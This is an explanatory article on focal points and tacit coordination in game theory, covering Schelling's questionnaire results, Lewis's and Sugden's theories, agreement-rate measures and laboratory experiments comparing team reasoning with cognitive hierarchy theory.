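# Focal points and agreed conventions: how separated agents make the same choice

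## The problem of matching a partner you cannot reach

In a coordination problem, two or more agents each do best by matching the others, and more than one matching outcome would do. Drivers who need to keep to the same side of the road face this problem, as do two friends who have lost each other in a city and want to meet. Agents who can talk can usually agree on an option quickly, but those who can't must each guess what the other will choose, knowing that the other is making the same kind of guess. A focal point is an option on which these guesses converge because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960, and it is now a standard topic in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

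The simplest version is a pure coordination game, in which the players' interests coincide completely. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the example of two people who want to meet. Each must go to one of three places, and neither cares where they meet. Suppose each gets a payoff (a number for how good the outcome is for that person) of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. In the table below, the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and the first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

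| | Place A | Place B | Place C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Place B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Place C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The three cells on the diagonal are equilibria. If both players are at B, for example, a player who went elsewhere alone would get 0 instead of 1. The other six cells are not equilibria, because a player at A whose partner is at B would do better by switching to B. With n places, the table has n cells where the players match and n² − n where they don't.

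Lewis's definition of a coordination problem is a little looser than this table. People can care somewhat about where they meet, and even disagree about it, as long as those differences are small compared with the difference between meeting and missing each other. Lewis does require at least two equilibria in which each person would do worse by changing their choice alone and nobody wishes that anyone else had chosen differently. With only one such equilibrium, the task would be close to trivial, because each person could work out the best choice, assume that the other had done the same, and go there.

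### Why payoffs are not enough

The payoffs don't distinguish A from B or C, since swapping the names of any two places leaves the table unchanged. A player who goes by payoffs alone therefore has no reason to favour one place, and can treat them all alike only by choosing at random with equal chances. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove more generally that uniform random choice is the only way of playing a pure coordination game that stays the same when someone renames the options or swaps the players.

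A player who picks uniformly at random among n options matches the partner with probability 1/n, whatever the partner does. No player can guarantee a better chance, because the partner might also be choosing uniformly, and then every option has the same 1/n chance of matching. This benchmark is 1/2 with two options, 1/10 with ten, and very small for an open request such as "name a city". Uniform random choice by both players is an equilibrium despite the low chance of matching, because neither player can improve on 1/n by changing strategy alone.

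Thinking harder does not by itself tell the first player where to go. She wants to go where the second player will go, and she can try to predict his choice by reproducing his reasoning. But his reasoning depends on where he expects her to go, which depends on where he thinks she expects him to go, and so on. Lewis finds that she can still reach a decision if she has an expectation about somebody's action at any level of this regress. For example, if she thinks he expects her to expect him at B, she can reason back down to a decision to go to B. The regress does not supply that initial expectation, so it has to come from somewhere else.

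A player's expectation about the partner need not be strong. In the table above, a player does best by going to B if they think the partner is even slightly more likely to go there than to either of the other places. The player needs more confidence when a miss brings a large loss. Lewis gives a game with two options. The first yields 3 if the partner also chooses it and loses 26 if the partner does not, while the second yields 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. A player should choose the first option only with more than 0.9 confidence that the partner will too.

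### What labels add

A label is the name, picture or position by which agents tell options apart when payoffs do not distinguish them. *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, by the economist Robert Sugden, revisits an example that the philosopher Gauthier gave in 1975. It is 1910, and a woman is travelling from Leicester to London, where a friend has promised to meet her train at five past twelve. Both realise too late to send word that two trains arrive at that minute, a Midland Railway train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither person minds which station they meet at. Choosing the same station is worth 5 to each of them, and choosing different stations is worth 0.

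If they choose on payoffs alone, they have a 0.5 chance of meeting, so each can expect a payoff of 2.5. But regular travellers on that route would probably know that the Midland ran more trains and carried more passengers. This doesn't change the payoffs, but it makes the Midland the train to think of first. An option's tendency to stand out to an agent is called salience. If each of them notices that the Midland stands out and expects the other to notice it too, both go to St Pancras.

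Gauthier held that a person who maximises utility has to work from the payoffs, so the Midland's greater traffic could not in itself be a reason to choose it. To solve this, he had the players describe their options differently. Instead of choosing between "Midland" and "Great Central", each chooses between "seek the option that stands out" and "ignore what stands out and pick at random". They are certain to meet if both seek, but meet only half the time if either picks at random.

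| | Seek what stands out | Ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| **Seek what stands out** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Ignore it** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Now one outcome is better for both players than any other, so they can identify it from the payoffs. Sugden thinks this is a longer way of reaching the conclusion Schelling had already reached. Schelling argued that people who follow a theory of correct play should do at least as well as people without one. Players who follow a theory that rules out using the railway's name have a 0.5 chance of meeting, while two travellers who have never heard of the theory and simply think of the Midland will do better. Schelling's argument is hard to reject for games where nobody loses when the players use a label.

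The second table does not fully solve the problem either. Sugden gives the example of two footballers who must go the same way without speaking. They have a 10 per cent chance of a goal if both go left and an 11 per cent chance if both go right, but right is the better move for each player only if the other also goes right. Gauthier added a principle that players should choose the equilibrium that, compared with every other, is better for at least one player and worse for none. Sugden replies that this principle answers the question "what should we do?" and cannot be derived by asking "what should I do, given what I expect of him?" How people actually get from a salient option to a choice is therefore a question for experiment as well as logic.

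The players must also share labels. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with a two-option game. If the players cannot rely on common names, rewarding them for choosing the same option poses the same problem as rewarding them for choosing different options, because renaming one player's options turns the first payoff table into the second. Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, accounts for this by separating the structure of a game from each player's private description of it. In his theory, a player chooses a rule for picking a label out of that description. A friend who had never travelled from Leicester would know the two stations and the arrival time, but their description would not include "the busier line", so the rule "take the busier line" would be no use to the pair.

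### Where matching expectations come from

The agents' chain of expectations has to start somewhere, and Lewis describes three ways they can form expectations that fit each other's. They can make an agreement, follow a precedent, or each choose the option that stands out.

An agreement is especially effective where it is possible. Two people who run into each other today can make an appointment for tomorrow. Each has then seen the other show an interest in meeting and an intention to go to a certain place, and each has seen the other take this in. They can remain free to change their plans, because once each expects to find the other at the place, going there is in their own interest. A binding promise can remove the problem altogether, because if one person will go to the place no matter what, the other only has to follow. However, separated agents have to agree before they part, and their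 agreement has to fit the situation they later find themselves in.

A precedent is an earlier solution to a similar problem that the agents use as a guide to the present one. Two people who met at B yesterday and discover today that they must meet again may well both return to B, even if they first met there by luck. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study players who face the same coordination game repeatedly and do not know how their partners will choose among several equally good matches. In some of their examples, the players use precedents as focal points. A precedent repeated often enough can become a convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), summarising Lewis, describes as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem.

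Lewis counts precedent as one source of salience, since an option that worked last time stands out. The two are still worth distinguishing, because precedent requires the agents to know of an earlier case and to see the same likeness between it and the new one. A shared sense of what stands out can work even when the partners have no history and neither has met the problem before, but one option has to be unique in some respect that both agents will notice and will expect each other to notice. It doesn't have to be good, so the one dreadful café in a street of decent ones would work as a meeting place. Coordination is harder when several options are each unique in a different way, because the agents also have to agree, without discussing it, on which kind of uniqueness matters more.

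### Measuring how well a group matches

To compare groups of agents, researchers need a number for how often their members match. The agreement rate is the probability that two members drawn at random gave the same answer. Many papers call it the coordination index; Ballestero and colleagues prefer "agreement rate" because the same number is useful in tasks where the aim is to differ. If N people answer and m_j of them choose option j, then

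agreement rate = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / N(N − 1),

where the sum runs over all the options. The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to draw one person and then a different one. The top counts the draws in which both chose the same thing.

Suppose ten people face three options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. Each of the six matches five of the nine other people, each of the three matches two, and the last person matches nobody. This gives 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36 matches out of a possible 10×9 = 90, so the agreement rate is 0.40, well below the 60 per cent who chose the favourite. If the experimenter pairs these people at random and the game pays 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, the average payoff is also 0.40.

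How good an agreement rate of 0.40 is depends on the number of options, since random choice would give about 0.33 with three options and 0.10 with ten. The normalised agreement rate corrects for this by multiplying the agreement rate by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1. Here the score is 0.40 × 3 = 1.2, a little better than chance, while with ten options it would be 4. The highest possible score also rises with the number of options, from 3 with three options to 10 with ten. Open questions such as "name a city" have no fixed number of options, so only the plain rate is available for them.

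The measure extends to pairs drawn from two different groups. It is the sum, over all options, of the share of the first group that chose the option times the share of the second group that did. If a second group of ten splits 2, 7 and 1 over the same three options, its members agree with one another at a rate of 0.49, higher than in the first group. Across the two groups the rate is 0.6×0.2 + 0.3×0.7 + 0.1×0.1 = 0.34, almost exactly the rate expected by chance, because the groups favour different options.

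The first of two questions about agents who cannot communicate is whether agents with the same training match more reliably than people with the same culture. At the extreme, two copies of a deterministic program given the same input always produce the same output, so their agreement rate is 1. Real AI systems usually differ more than that, but Ballestero and colleagues list reasons to expect them to do well. Many learned from similar data and share much of their design, some are the same model with small adaptations, and they may be better than people at finding focal points because they can take in so much information quickly. People who grew up in the same country also share a great deal, and unlike a program, they can draw on it without identical inputs.

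In theory, a shared sense of the obvious could fail in several ways. Two options may stand out for different reasons, the agents may describe the options to themselves in different terms, or a precedent may fit the new situation in two ways that point to different choices.

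## Schelling's questions: meeting in New York, heads or tails

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes trying a set of coordination puzzles on an "unscientific sample" of people in New Haven, Connecticut. The book was first published in 1960, so the answers date from around the 1950s. In each puzzle, people tried to give the same answer as a partner or group who were also trying to match them. About forty people answered most of the questions, and 22 answered the one about voting.

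| Question | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 7, slightly ahead of 100 | 37 of 41 chose 7, 100 or 13 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Choose a place to meet someone in New York City | Information booth, Grand Central Station | More than half |
| Choose the time for that meeting | Noon | Nearly all |
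| Write a positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Split $100 between piles A and B | $50 in each | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot | Robinson, who led the first ballot by 29 votes to 28 | 20 of 22 |

In the heads-or-tails question, each of the 36 people who said heads would match 35 of the 41 others, and each of the 6 who said tails would match 5. The agreement rate is (36×35 + 6×5) / (42×41) = 1290/1722, or about 0.75. Two people choosing at random would match half the time. Although 42 is a small sample, luck is a poor explanation, because 42 random choices would produce 36 or more heads only about once in 700,000 tries.

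The grid of squares had a lower agreement rate but exceeded chance by a larger factor. Alone, the 24 people who ticked the upper left corner give a rate of 0.34, while random choice among sixteen squares would give 0.06. The normalised agreement rate is therefore at least 5.4, compared with 1.5 for heads or tails.

People coordinated less well on other questions. In the row of six numbers, 7 comes first and 100 is the roundest, and a player who notices both has no obvious way to tell which one the partner will choose. When asked to name an amount of money, most people seem to have thought of a round number. Of the 41, 38 wrote a power of ten, but only 12 wrote a million.

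Schelling also tried to make the voting question harder by having two of the candidates, Jones and Robinson, tie with 28 votes each on the first ballot. He expected to show how much trouble a tie causes, but 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier on the list.

### One house and many crossroads

In another puzzle, two people parachute into an unfamiliar area and need to find each other quickly. Each has a map and knows the other has one too, but neither knows where the other has landed. On a map with a single bridge, 7 of 8 respondents chose the bridge.

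The meeting place people chose depended on the map. When it showed many houses and one crossroads, they went to the crossroads. When it showed many crossroads and one house, most went to the house. In one trial with the second kind of map, eleven people chose the house and would have met there. The four who chose crossroads each picked a different one and would have met no one.

A place that is the only one of its kind is more noticeable, but Schelling thinks it may matter more that its uniqueness removes ambiguity. Houses might stand out most on a map, but if there are three similar ones, two people who each choose a house have only a one in three chance of meeting. Someone who realises this has a reason to look for something that occurs only once. Similarly, a couple who lose each other in a department store can't rely on meeting at the lost-and-found desk if the store has several.

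### When the players prefer different matches

Schelling then tried a version of heads or tails in which the two players preferred different outcomes. If both say heads, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2, and the prizes are reversed if both say tails. They get nothing if their answers differ. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 in B's.

If every A played every B, they would match 58 per cent of the time, well below the 75 per cent in the original game. The A's would earn about $1.66 on average and the B's about $1.25. Players who tossed coins would also average $1.25, so nearly all the benefit of the focal point would go to the A's. But a B who chose tails against these A's would earn only about $0.82 on average, compared with $1.45 for choosing heads.

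People did better with a stronger convention, alphabetical order. Three players, each holding one of the letters A, B and C, had to write the letters in the same order. If they succeeded, the player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Of 40 people, 33 chose alphabetical order, including 14 of the 16 C's, who stood to gain least from it. One A, one B and one C drawn at random from this sample would all write ABC about 55 per cent of the time, while three players choosing an order at random would all match once in 36 times.

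In another of Schelling's questions, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to decide, without talking, how to share a $25 tax. Most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to the incomes. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most switched to an equal split. In his view, the extra facts made the income figures less conspicuous. If that is right, giving two agents more shared information can make a particular focal point harder to find.

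### Why correct play has to use labels

These results bear on a rule common in game theory when Schelling wrote, that the names of the rows, columns and players should not affect how people play. He rejects it for coordination problems, both as a rule for correct play and as a description of what people do.

In his example, one player names a card from a deck of 52 and the other tries to guess it. If the first player wants to avoid a correct guess, picking at random is a good plan, because it holds the guesser to a 1 in 52 chance. Now suppose the first player wants the other to guess correctly, and the guesser knows this. Picking at random still gives the guesser only a 1 in 52 chance, which is now very bad for both. They would do better to search for a card that both might think of.

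As described in the previous section, Schelling argued that people who follow a theory of correct play should do at least as well as people without one. The questionnaire gives an idea of how much players would lose by ignoring labels. Someone who said heads would match a random member of the New Haven sample 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who ignored the labels and tossed a coin.

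The players can't tell from the argument which label to use, and Schelling doesn't think they could work it out by pure reasoning. He says experiments are needed to find out how well people can match. Even drawing the payoff table changes the problem, because it puts one row at the top and another in the middle. He thinks finding the clue often takes imagination more than logic, and that poets might be better at it than logicians.

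### Why people answer 1

Logic plays a larger part in the question about positive numbers. Schelling found that people asked simply to pick a number mostly gave numbers like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When they had to match others who were also trying to match, they most often chose 1.

He explains the change by noting that somebody looking for the number most people like will find too many candidates and no good way to choose among them. It is easier to look for a rule that leads to only one answer. Among the positive whole numbers, "choose the smallest" is such a rule because it gives 1, while "choose the largest" gives no answer because there is no largest number.

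Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, show how fragile a focal point can be. Suppose the players must choose from 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9. The number 1 stands out as the lowest, but 9 also stands out as the highest and 2 as the only even number. Two people who both look for the number that stands out could easily choose differently. When they can choose any positive number, there is no highest number and there are many even ones, so fewer numbers stand out besides 1.

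### Picking and matching

Schelling's questionnaires don't show why so many people said heads. Respondents might have worked out that others would say it, or it might have been the first word that came to mind. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs to know what people say when they have no reason to match each other's answers.

In a controlled experiment reported in *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked people open questions, such as to name a flower or a number. Some had nothing to gain from matching. Others tried to give the same answer as a partner and were paid when they succeeded. People agreed more often when they were trying to match, so similar tastes alone don't explain the agreement. Ballestero and colleagues, who later repeated the design with both people and language models, credit the 1994 study with distinguishing three kinds of salience.

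An option's primary salience is how often people choose it when they are just picking. If many people think of roses when somebody asks for a flower, they will often match without trying. An option's secondary salience is how often people name it when guessing what others would most likely just pick. A person whose favourite flower is the orchid might still write "rose" because they expect others to pick it. An option has Schelling salience if it is singled out by the rule that would be most likely to produce a match if everyone used it.

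On the number question, a player relying on primary salience writes whatever number comes to mind, perhaps 13. One relying on secondary salience asks which number other people tend to pick, and might settle on 7. A player looking for Schelling salience asks which rule would bring everyone to the same number, and writes 1. The flower question and heads or tails are much less useful for telling these players apart, since all three could give the same answer, such as "rose" for the flower.

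The distinction also separates Schelling's idea from a better-known one by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Ballestero and colleagues treat this as a case of secondary salience, because the readers try to predict opinions about prettiness, or opinions about those opinions. Schelling points out that his solution differs because players of the number game can stop asking which number is popular and look for a unique one.

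### How often people match on everyday questions

In 2009, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues measured agreement rates in an experiment at the University of East Anglia. They asked 100 students to try to match a randomly chosen partner on sixteen topics. Each student answered eight topics as open questions and the other eight by choosing from five options. The options were the most common answers in a pilot of the open questions.

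| Topic | Open question: top answer | Agreement rate | List of five: top answer | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Football | 0.85 | Football | 0.65 |
| Flowers | Rose | 0.53 | Rose | 0.35 |
| Car makers | Ford | 0.42 | Ferrari | 0.33 |
| Cities | London | 0.42 | Norwich | 0.46 |
| Metals | Iron | 0.24 | Gold | 0.57 |
| Positive numbers | 1 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.27 |

Choosing at random from the five listed numbers would give an agreement rate of 0.20, so the students did only a little better than chance on that question. They did much better than chance on the open question, but an agreement rate of 0.18 still means that at most about 42 per cent of them could have written 1. That limit is close to the two-fifths in New Haven half a century earlier. Schelling's reasoning about the smallest number may be good, but it did not persuade a majority in either group.

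Agreement was significantly higher for the open question on six of the sixteen topics (at the 10 per cent level), and higher for the list on only one, metals. The experimenters had expected people to match more often when choosing from a list. A second experiment asked people to apply particular rules, such as choosing their favourite or the odd one out. For every rule, people would have matched more often with the lists if everyone had used it. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found that people tend to use different rules for lists and for open questions, and think this helps to explain the result. Two people therefore need to pick the same rule as well as apply it in the same way.

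### Why Grand Central Station

Schelling suspected that the New York answer depended partly on where his respondents lived. Trains from New Haven arrived at Grand Central, so his respondents would easily have thought of it. In a blog post about the book, also called *The Strategy of Conflict*, a reader from Long Island chose noon at the main information concourse of Pennsylvania Station, because trains from Long Island came in there. This is only one person's answer, but it fits Schelling's suspicion. The Long Islander and a typical New Haven respondent would both have gone to a station's information area at noon, but they would have missed each other because they chose different stations.

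Hargreaves Heap and colleagues suggest instead that Grand Central was a popular answer because more people passed through it in a day than through anywhere else. If so, people from other places should also choose it, as long as they know how busy it is. A sample from one city can't separate the two explanations, since both predict that people in New Haven will say Grand Central.

The Norwich students' answers about cities also suggest that location matters. Norwich was the top answer in the pilot and when the main group chose from the list, but London came first when the main group could name any city. Norwich probably wouldn't beat London, New York and Tokyo in many other places. The students could presumably see that both Norwich and London were reasonable answers, but they still had to guess which one their partner would choose.

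What stands out also depends on the period. In the question about money, two of the three answers that were not powers of ten were $64 and $64,000, the top prizes on an American radio quiz and its television successor. Few people would think of either today. What stands out can also depend on specialist knowledge. Schelling expects most people lost in a circular area to head for the centre, but thinks that only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

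Some clues depend much less on a shared culture. Schelling cites a 1959 proposal by the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison to listen for radio signals from other civilisations at 1420 megacycles. They chose this frequency, that of a strong radio emission from hydrogen, because they thought every observer in the universe must know it.

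## Amsterdam and Nottingham: how people find the matching answer

People might match by looking for a rule with only one answer, as Schelling thought they did when they wrote the number 1, or by predicting what others will pick. Economists have developed these explanations into rival theories, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory respectively. Both can explain an answer like heads, so experimenters have had to find questions for which the theories predict different answers.

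### Expecting a partner who thinks less

In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player assumes that their partners reason less deeply than they do, and responds accordingly. A level-0 player picks an option without thinking about matching. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and chooses whatever that partner is most likely to pick. A level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 partners and chooses the best reply to that mixture, and so on. In the closely related level-k theory, players expect a partner exactly one level below them. In both theories, the endless chain of expectations that Lewis described stops at level 0, because a level-0 player doesn't try to predict anything.

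In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used a question with four makes of car: Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Suppose that 40 per cent of people who are only picking (level 0) say Ferrari, 30 per cent Porsche, 20 per cent Jaguar and 10 per cent Ford. A level-1 player says Ferrari because it has the best chance of matching such a partner, 0.4. A level-2 player who thinks the partner has a one in four chance of being at level 0, and is otherwise at level 1, also says Ferrari. It matches with probability 1/4 × 0.4 + 3/4 = 0.85, compared with 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.075 for Porsche, the next best choice. Players at every higher level say Ferrari for the same reason.

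Someone who has to guess what another person picked faces the same problem as a level-1 player, and should also say Ferrari. So if people match by reasoning this way, those trying to match should give the same answers as those guessing, though they might agree with one another somewhat more often. If 60 per cent of guessers think Ferrari is the favourite and 40 per cent think it is Porsche, a level-2 player who knows this will choose Ferrari, even if they would have guessed Porsche themselves. This leads more people to choose an answer that guessers already favour, but it cannot lead everybody to choose Ford, which few people pick and few would guess.

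This prediction assumes that level-0 players pick whatever appeals to them or stands out. Many economists instead assume that level-0 players choose each option with equal probability, and that version of the theory needs separate tests.

### Asking what would work for both

A player who uses team reasoning asks which rule would be best for all the players to follow, and then follows it, rather than starting by predicting the partner's choice. Sugden's two footballers, who had to run the same way without speaking, could each choose a direction by asking "what should we do?"

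With the same invented numbers, a team reasoner choosing a car could compare these rules:

| Rule, if both players follow it | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Choose the car you like best | 0.30 |
| Choose any luxury car | 0.33 |
| Choose the car most people like best, when half the players think this is Ferrari and half think it is Porsche | 0.50 |
| Choose the everyday car | 1.00 |

The Ford does best because it is the only everyday car on the list, whether or not anybody likes Fords. If everyone knew which car was the favourite, choosing the favourite would also produce a match every time, so a team reasoner will sometimes give the popular answer. Unlike a player in cognitive hierarchy theory, a team reasoner can also give an unpopular one.

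In the actual experiment, people who were trying to match chose Ford most often, and Bardsley and colleagues counted this as evidence for team reasoning. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, point to a similar pattern with pictures. Options with uniquely negative associations often work well as focal points, even though we might expect people who are just picking to prefer a smiling face to a sad one.

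### Picking, guessing and matching

Bardsley and colleagues ran their experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using a different set of fourteen questions in each city. They gave three instructions. Under "pick", people simply chose an answer, which measures primary salience. Under "guess", they tried to name what somebody else had picked, which measures secondary salience. Under "coordinate", they tried to give the same answer as a partner who was also trying to match. The samples were small, around 50 participants according to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes putting the same questions to language models.

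*Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) reports that guessing and coordinating sometimes produced different favourite answers, as team reasoning allows, but that the salience-based version of cognitive hierarchy theory did well on many other questions. According to *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019), the results from one of the two laboratories mainly supported team reasoning, while those from the other mainly supported level-k reasoning.

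The experimenters changed the questions as well as the city, so the different results may not reflect a difference between the two populations. The Nottingham participants might have answered the Amsterdam questions just as the Amsterdam participants did.

### Three tens and a nine

Between the word questions, participants played games in which some options paid more than others. Schelling described a game of this kind in 1960, with four options that pay 10, 10, 10 and 9. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2023) explain it with cards. Each player sees four cards with these numbers on their faces. Every card has a different pattern on its back, which the players can't see, and the experimenter shuffles the cards separately for each player. The players win the amount on the card only if they choose cards with the same pattern.

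If both players choose a 10, they have a one in three chance of choosing the same one, so each can expect about 3.33. If both choose the 9, each gets 9 for certain. Choosing the 9 is therefore a much better rule for both to follow, even though every other card is worth more.

A player in a cognitive hierarchy will not normally find this rule. Suppose level-0 players choose at random. A level-1 player has a one in four chance of matching with any card, and so expects 2.5 from a 10 and 2.25 from the 9. The level-1 player therefore takes a 10, and so do players at every higher level. If level-0 players are drawn to the larger prize, the 9 looks even worse to a level-1 player, because nobody at level 0 would choose it.

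According to Faillo and colleagues, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the single lower number in games of this type. In Nottingham, people chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Two players who each choose at random, with equal probability, among 10, 10, 10 and 9 can expect only about 2.44 each.

A player who understands the joint rule still has to consider whether the partner will follow it. If a share s of possible partners choose the 9 and the rest spread themselves evenly over the three 10s, choosing the 9 earns 9s on average and choosing a 10 earns (10/3)(1 − s). The 9 is better only if s is above 10/37, or about 27 per cent. The large majorities in Amsterdam were well above this threshold. In Nottingham, where about a quarter of players would have chosen the 9, a player who understood the joint rule would have done slightly better on average by choosing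 a 10.

Bardsley and colleagues suggested that the word questions caused the difference. In Amsterdam, the focal point of many of these questions was an odd one out. People who had just matched on odd ones out may have carried the habit over to the number games, where the 9 was also the odd one out. The Nottingham questions used different labels and may not have prepared people in the same way.

The researchers conjectured this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, the Amsterdam participants succeeded partly because they had recently practised on similar problems. That would be closer to following a precedent than to sharing a culture, although nobody had shown them that the earlier answers worked.

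### A game with a penalty for missing

Cognitive hierarchy theory can also predict the 9 in the 10, 10, 10, 9 game, so the game distinguishes the theories less cleanly than it first appears to. Bardsley and Ule point out that a player might group the three 10s together and see just two options, "a 10" and "the 9". If a level-1 player thinks a level-0 partner chooses between these two with equal chances, choosing a 10 has an expected value of 1/2 × 1/3 × 10, or about 1.67, because the partner must also choose "a 10" and then pick the same one. The 9 has an expected value of 1/2 × 9 = 4.5, so the level-1 player chooses it. Grouping the cars into "an ordinary car" and "a luxury car" lets the theory predict Ford in the same way.

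To get round this, Bardsley and Ule used a game that the economist Herbert Gintis had proposed. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. Both win that amount if the numbers match, and both lose the larger amount if they differ. The best joint rule is "choose 10".

Against a partner who chooses at random, 10 is the worst choice, because it matches only once in ten tries and loses 10 the other nine times, for an average loss of 8. A player who chooses 3 wins 3 if the partner also chooses 3, loses 3 if the partner chooses 1 or 2, and otherwise loses the partner's number. The average is (3 − 6 − 49)/10, a loss of 5.2. Choosing 2 gives the same average, and no other number does better.

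Bardsley and Ule tested the game at the University of Amsterdam in 2006 with 44 people, who could lose some of their participation fee. Twenty-eight of them, or 64 per cent, chose 10. Only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When the same people knew that a computer would choose their partner's number at random, only six chose 10. So most people did not expect a human partner to choose at random.

To test whether people had chosen 10 only because it is a conspicuous number, Bardsley and Ule kept the numbers 1 to 10 but changed the prizes, so that the best match was 7, 8 or 5, depending on the version. They also made the best number harder to find. In one version, players had to work out that 59,049 is the fifth power of 9. About half of the players still chose the best number in each version (46, 50 and 50 per cent).

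These results are strong evidence against the idea that people match by responding to random choice. They are much weaker evidence against the salience-based version of cognitive hierarchy theory, which Bardsley and Ule did not set out to test. If level-0 players go for the largest prize without thinking about the penalty, players at every higher level should go for it too, so this version makes the same prediction as team reasoning. Also, around a third of players in the original game and half in the later ones did not choose the best joint number.

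### How one euro changes the answer

Faillo and colleagues varied the payoffs in games like the one with the nine. In April 2014, 126 students at the University of Trento each played eighteen games. Each game showed three circles of the same colour, labelled with what each player would get if both chose that circle. If they chose different circles, they got nothing. Team reasoning, as Faillo and colleagues define it, favours the third circle in all eighteen games. The table shows six of the games, with payoffs in euros.

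| Circle 1 | Circle 2 | Circle 3 | Students who chose circle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 1.6% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 13.5% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 43.7% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69.0% |
| 11, 9 | 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 88.9% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 11, 11 | 96.8% |

Level-k theory with random level-0 players predicts circle 3 only in the last of these six games. In the others, it predicts that a level-1 player chooses the circle with their own highest payoff. This prediction fits the second row well but fails badly in the fourth and fifth. Team reasoning fails in the games where level-k succeeds. Across all eighteen games, students' choices departed from chance in the direction team reasoning predicts in eleven, and in the direction level-k predicts in twelve. Both theories were wrong in two games.

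The only difference between the games in the second and fourth rows is that one player gets €1 less from each of the first two circles, yet the share choosing circle 3 rises from 13.5 to 69 per cent. Faillo and colleagues think equal payoffs make it easier for people to see an outcome as good for the pair. They also find that people tend to overlook a joint solution when each of the alternatives, taken alone, would be better for both players. This fits the explanation for Nottingham, since the Trento students had no word questions to get them used to odd ones out.

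Two students drawn at random from those who saw the same layout of the 10, 10, 9 game would have earned about €4 each on average, compared with €9 if everyone had chosen the odd circle, the 9. Students could also have used the circles' positions to settle on the same 10, but they showed little sign of doing so. This would have been a better plan than choosing the 9 only if each player had picked the same 10 about 95 per cent of the time.

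Even so, avoiding the 9 was not necessarily a mistake. With only two 10s, the 9 is worth choosing if more than about 36 per cent of partners will choose it, and far fewer did. Faillo and colleagues consider a related explanation, in which some players decide that 10 is best for the pair without noticing that there are two 10s. More careful players who expect such partners would then have to choose a 10 as well. The choices alone don't show whether a player reasoned this carefully or never thought about the pair at all.

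The large swings between games also mean that most students must have switched between ways of playing. Faillo and colleagues looked for separate groups of team reasoners and level-k reasoners and found no clear division. They doubt that any single theory will explain how people coordinate. Students are an unusual population, but Zheng and Zizzo (2020) found that Chinese tax administrators played coordination games of this kind almost the same way as students from similar backgrounds. The students were somewhat more attracted than the administrators to the team-reasoning answer when it was the only one that gave equal payoffs.

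More recent work has not settled the question. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reviews the matching experiments and concludes that most people can reason in either way, depending on details of the game. Its own experiment uses a different kind of task, in which 100 people claimed valuable discs scattered on a grid. If only one player claimed a disc, that player received its value, but if both claimed it, neither did. Claiming every disc could therefore never leave a player worse off, but if both players did so, they would get nothing.

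Between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything, depending on the game. Most of the others claimed a share that would have divided the discs as equally as possible, which is what a team reasoner should do. But someone who just thinks it is rude to take everything might make the same claim, so these claims are only partial evidence for team reasoning.

### Whether feeling like a team helps

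In most accounts of team reasoning, people ask "what should we do?" only when they think of themselves and their partner as a group. Thom and colleagues tested this with the card game and many variations on it. Some sets of cards separated team reasoners from people who always took the odd one out. With five 10s and a 1, for example, a pair who choose 10s at random can expect 2 each, so the odd card is the worse joint choice.

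In an online experiment with 629 British and American students, Thom and colleagues found that about 40 per cent generally made the team-reasoning choice, 45 per cent took one of the highest cards, and 15 per cent took the lowest or the odd one out. They tried to make some pairs feel more like a group, for instance by matching them on nationality and politics, but this changed neither how close people felt to their partners nor how they played. People who felt closer to their partners made slightly more team-reasoning choices, with a correlation of 0.18.

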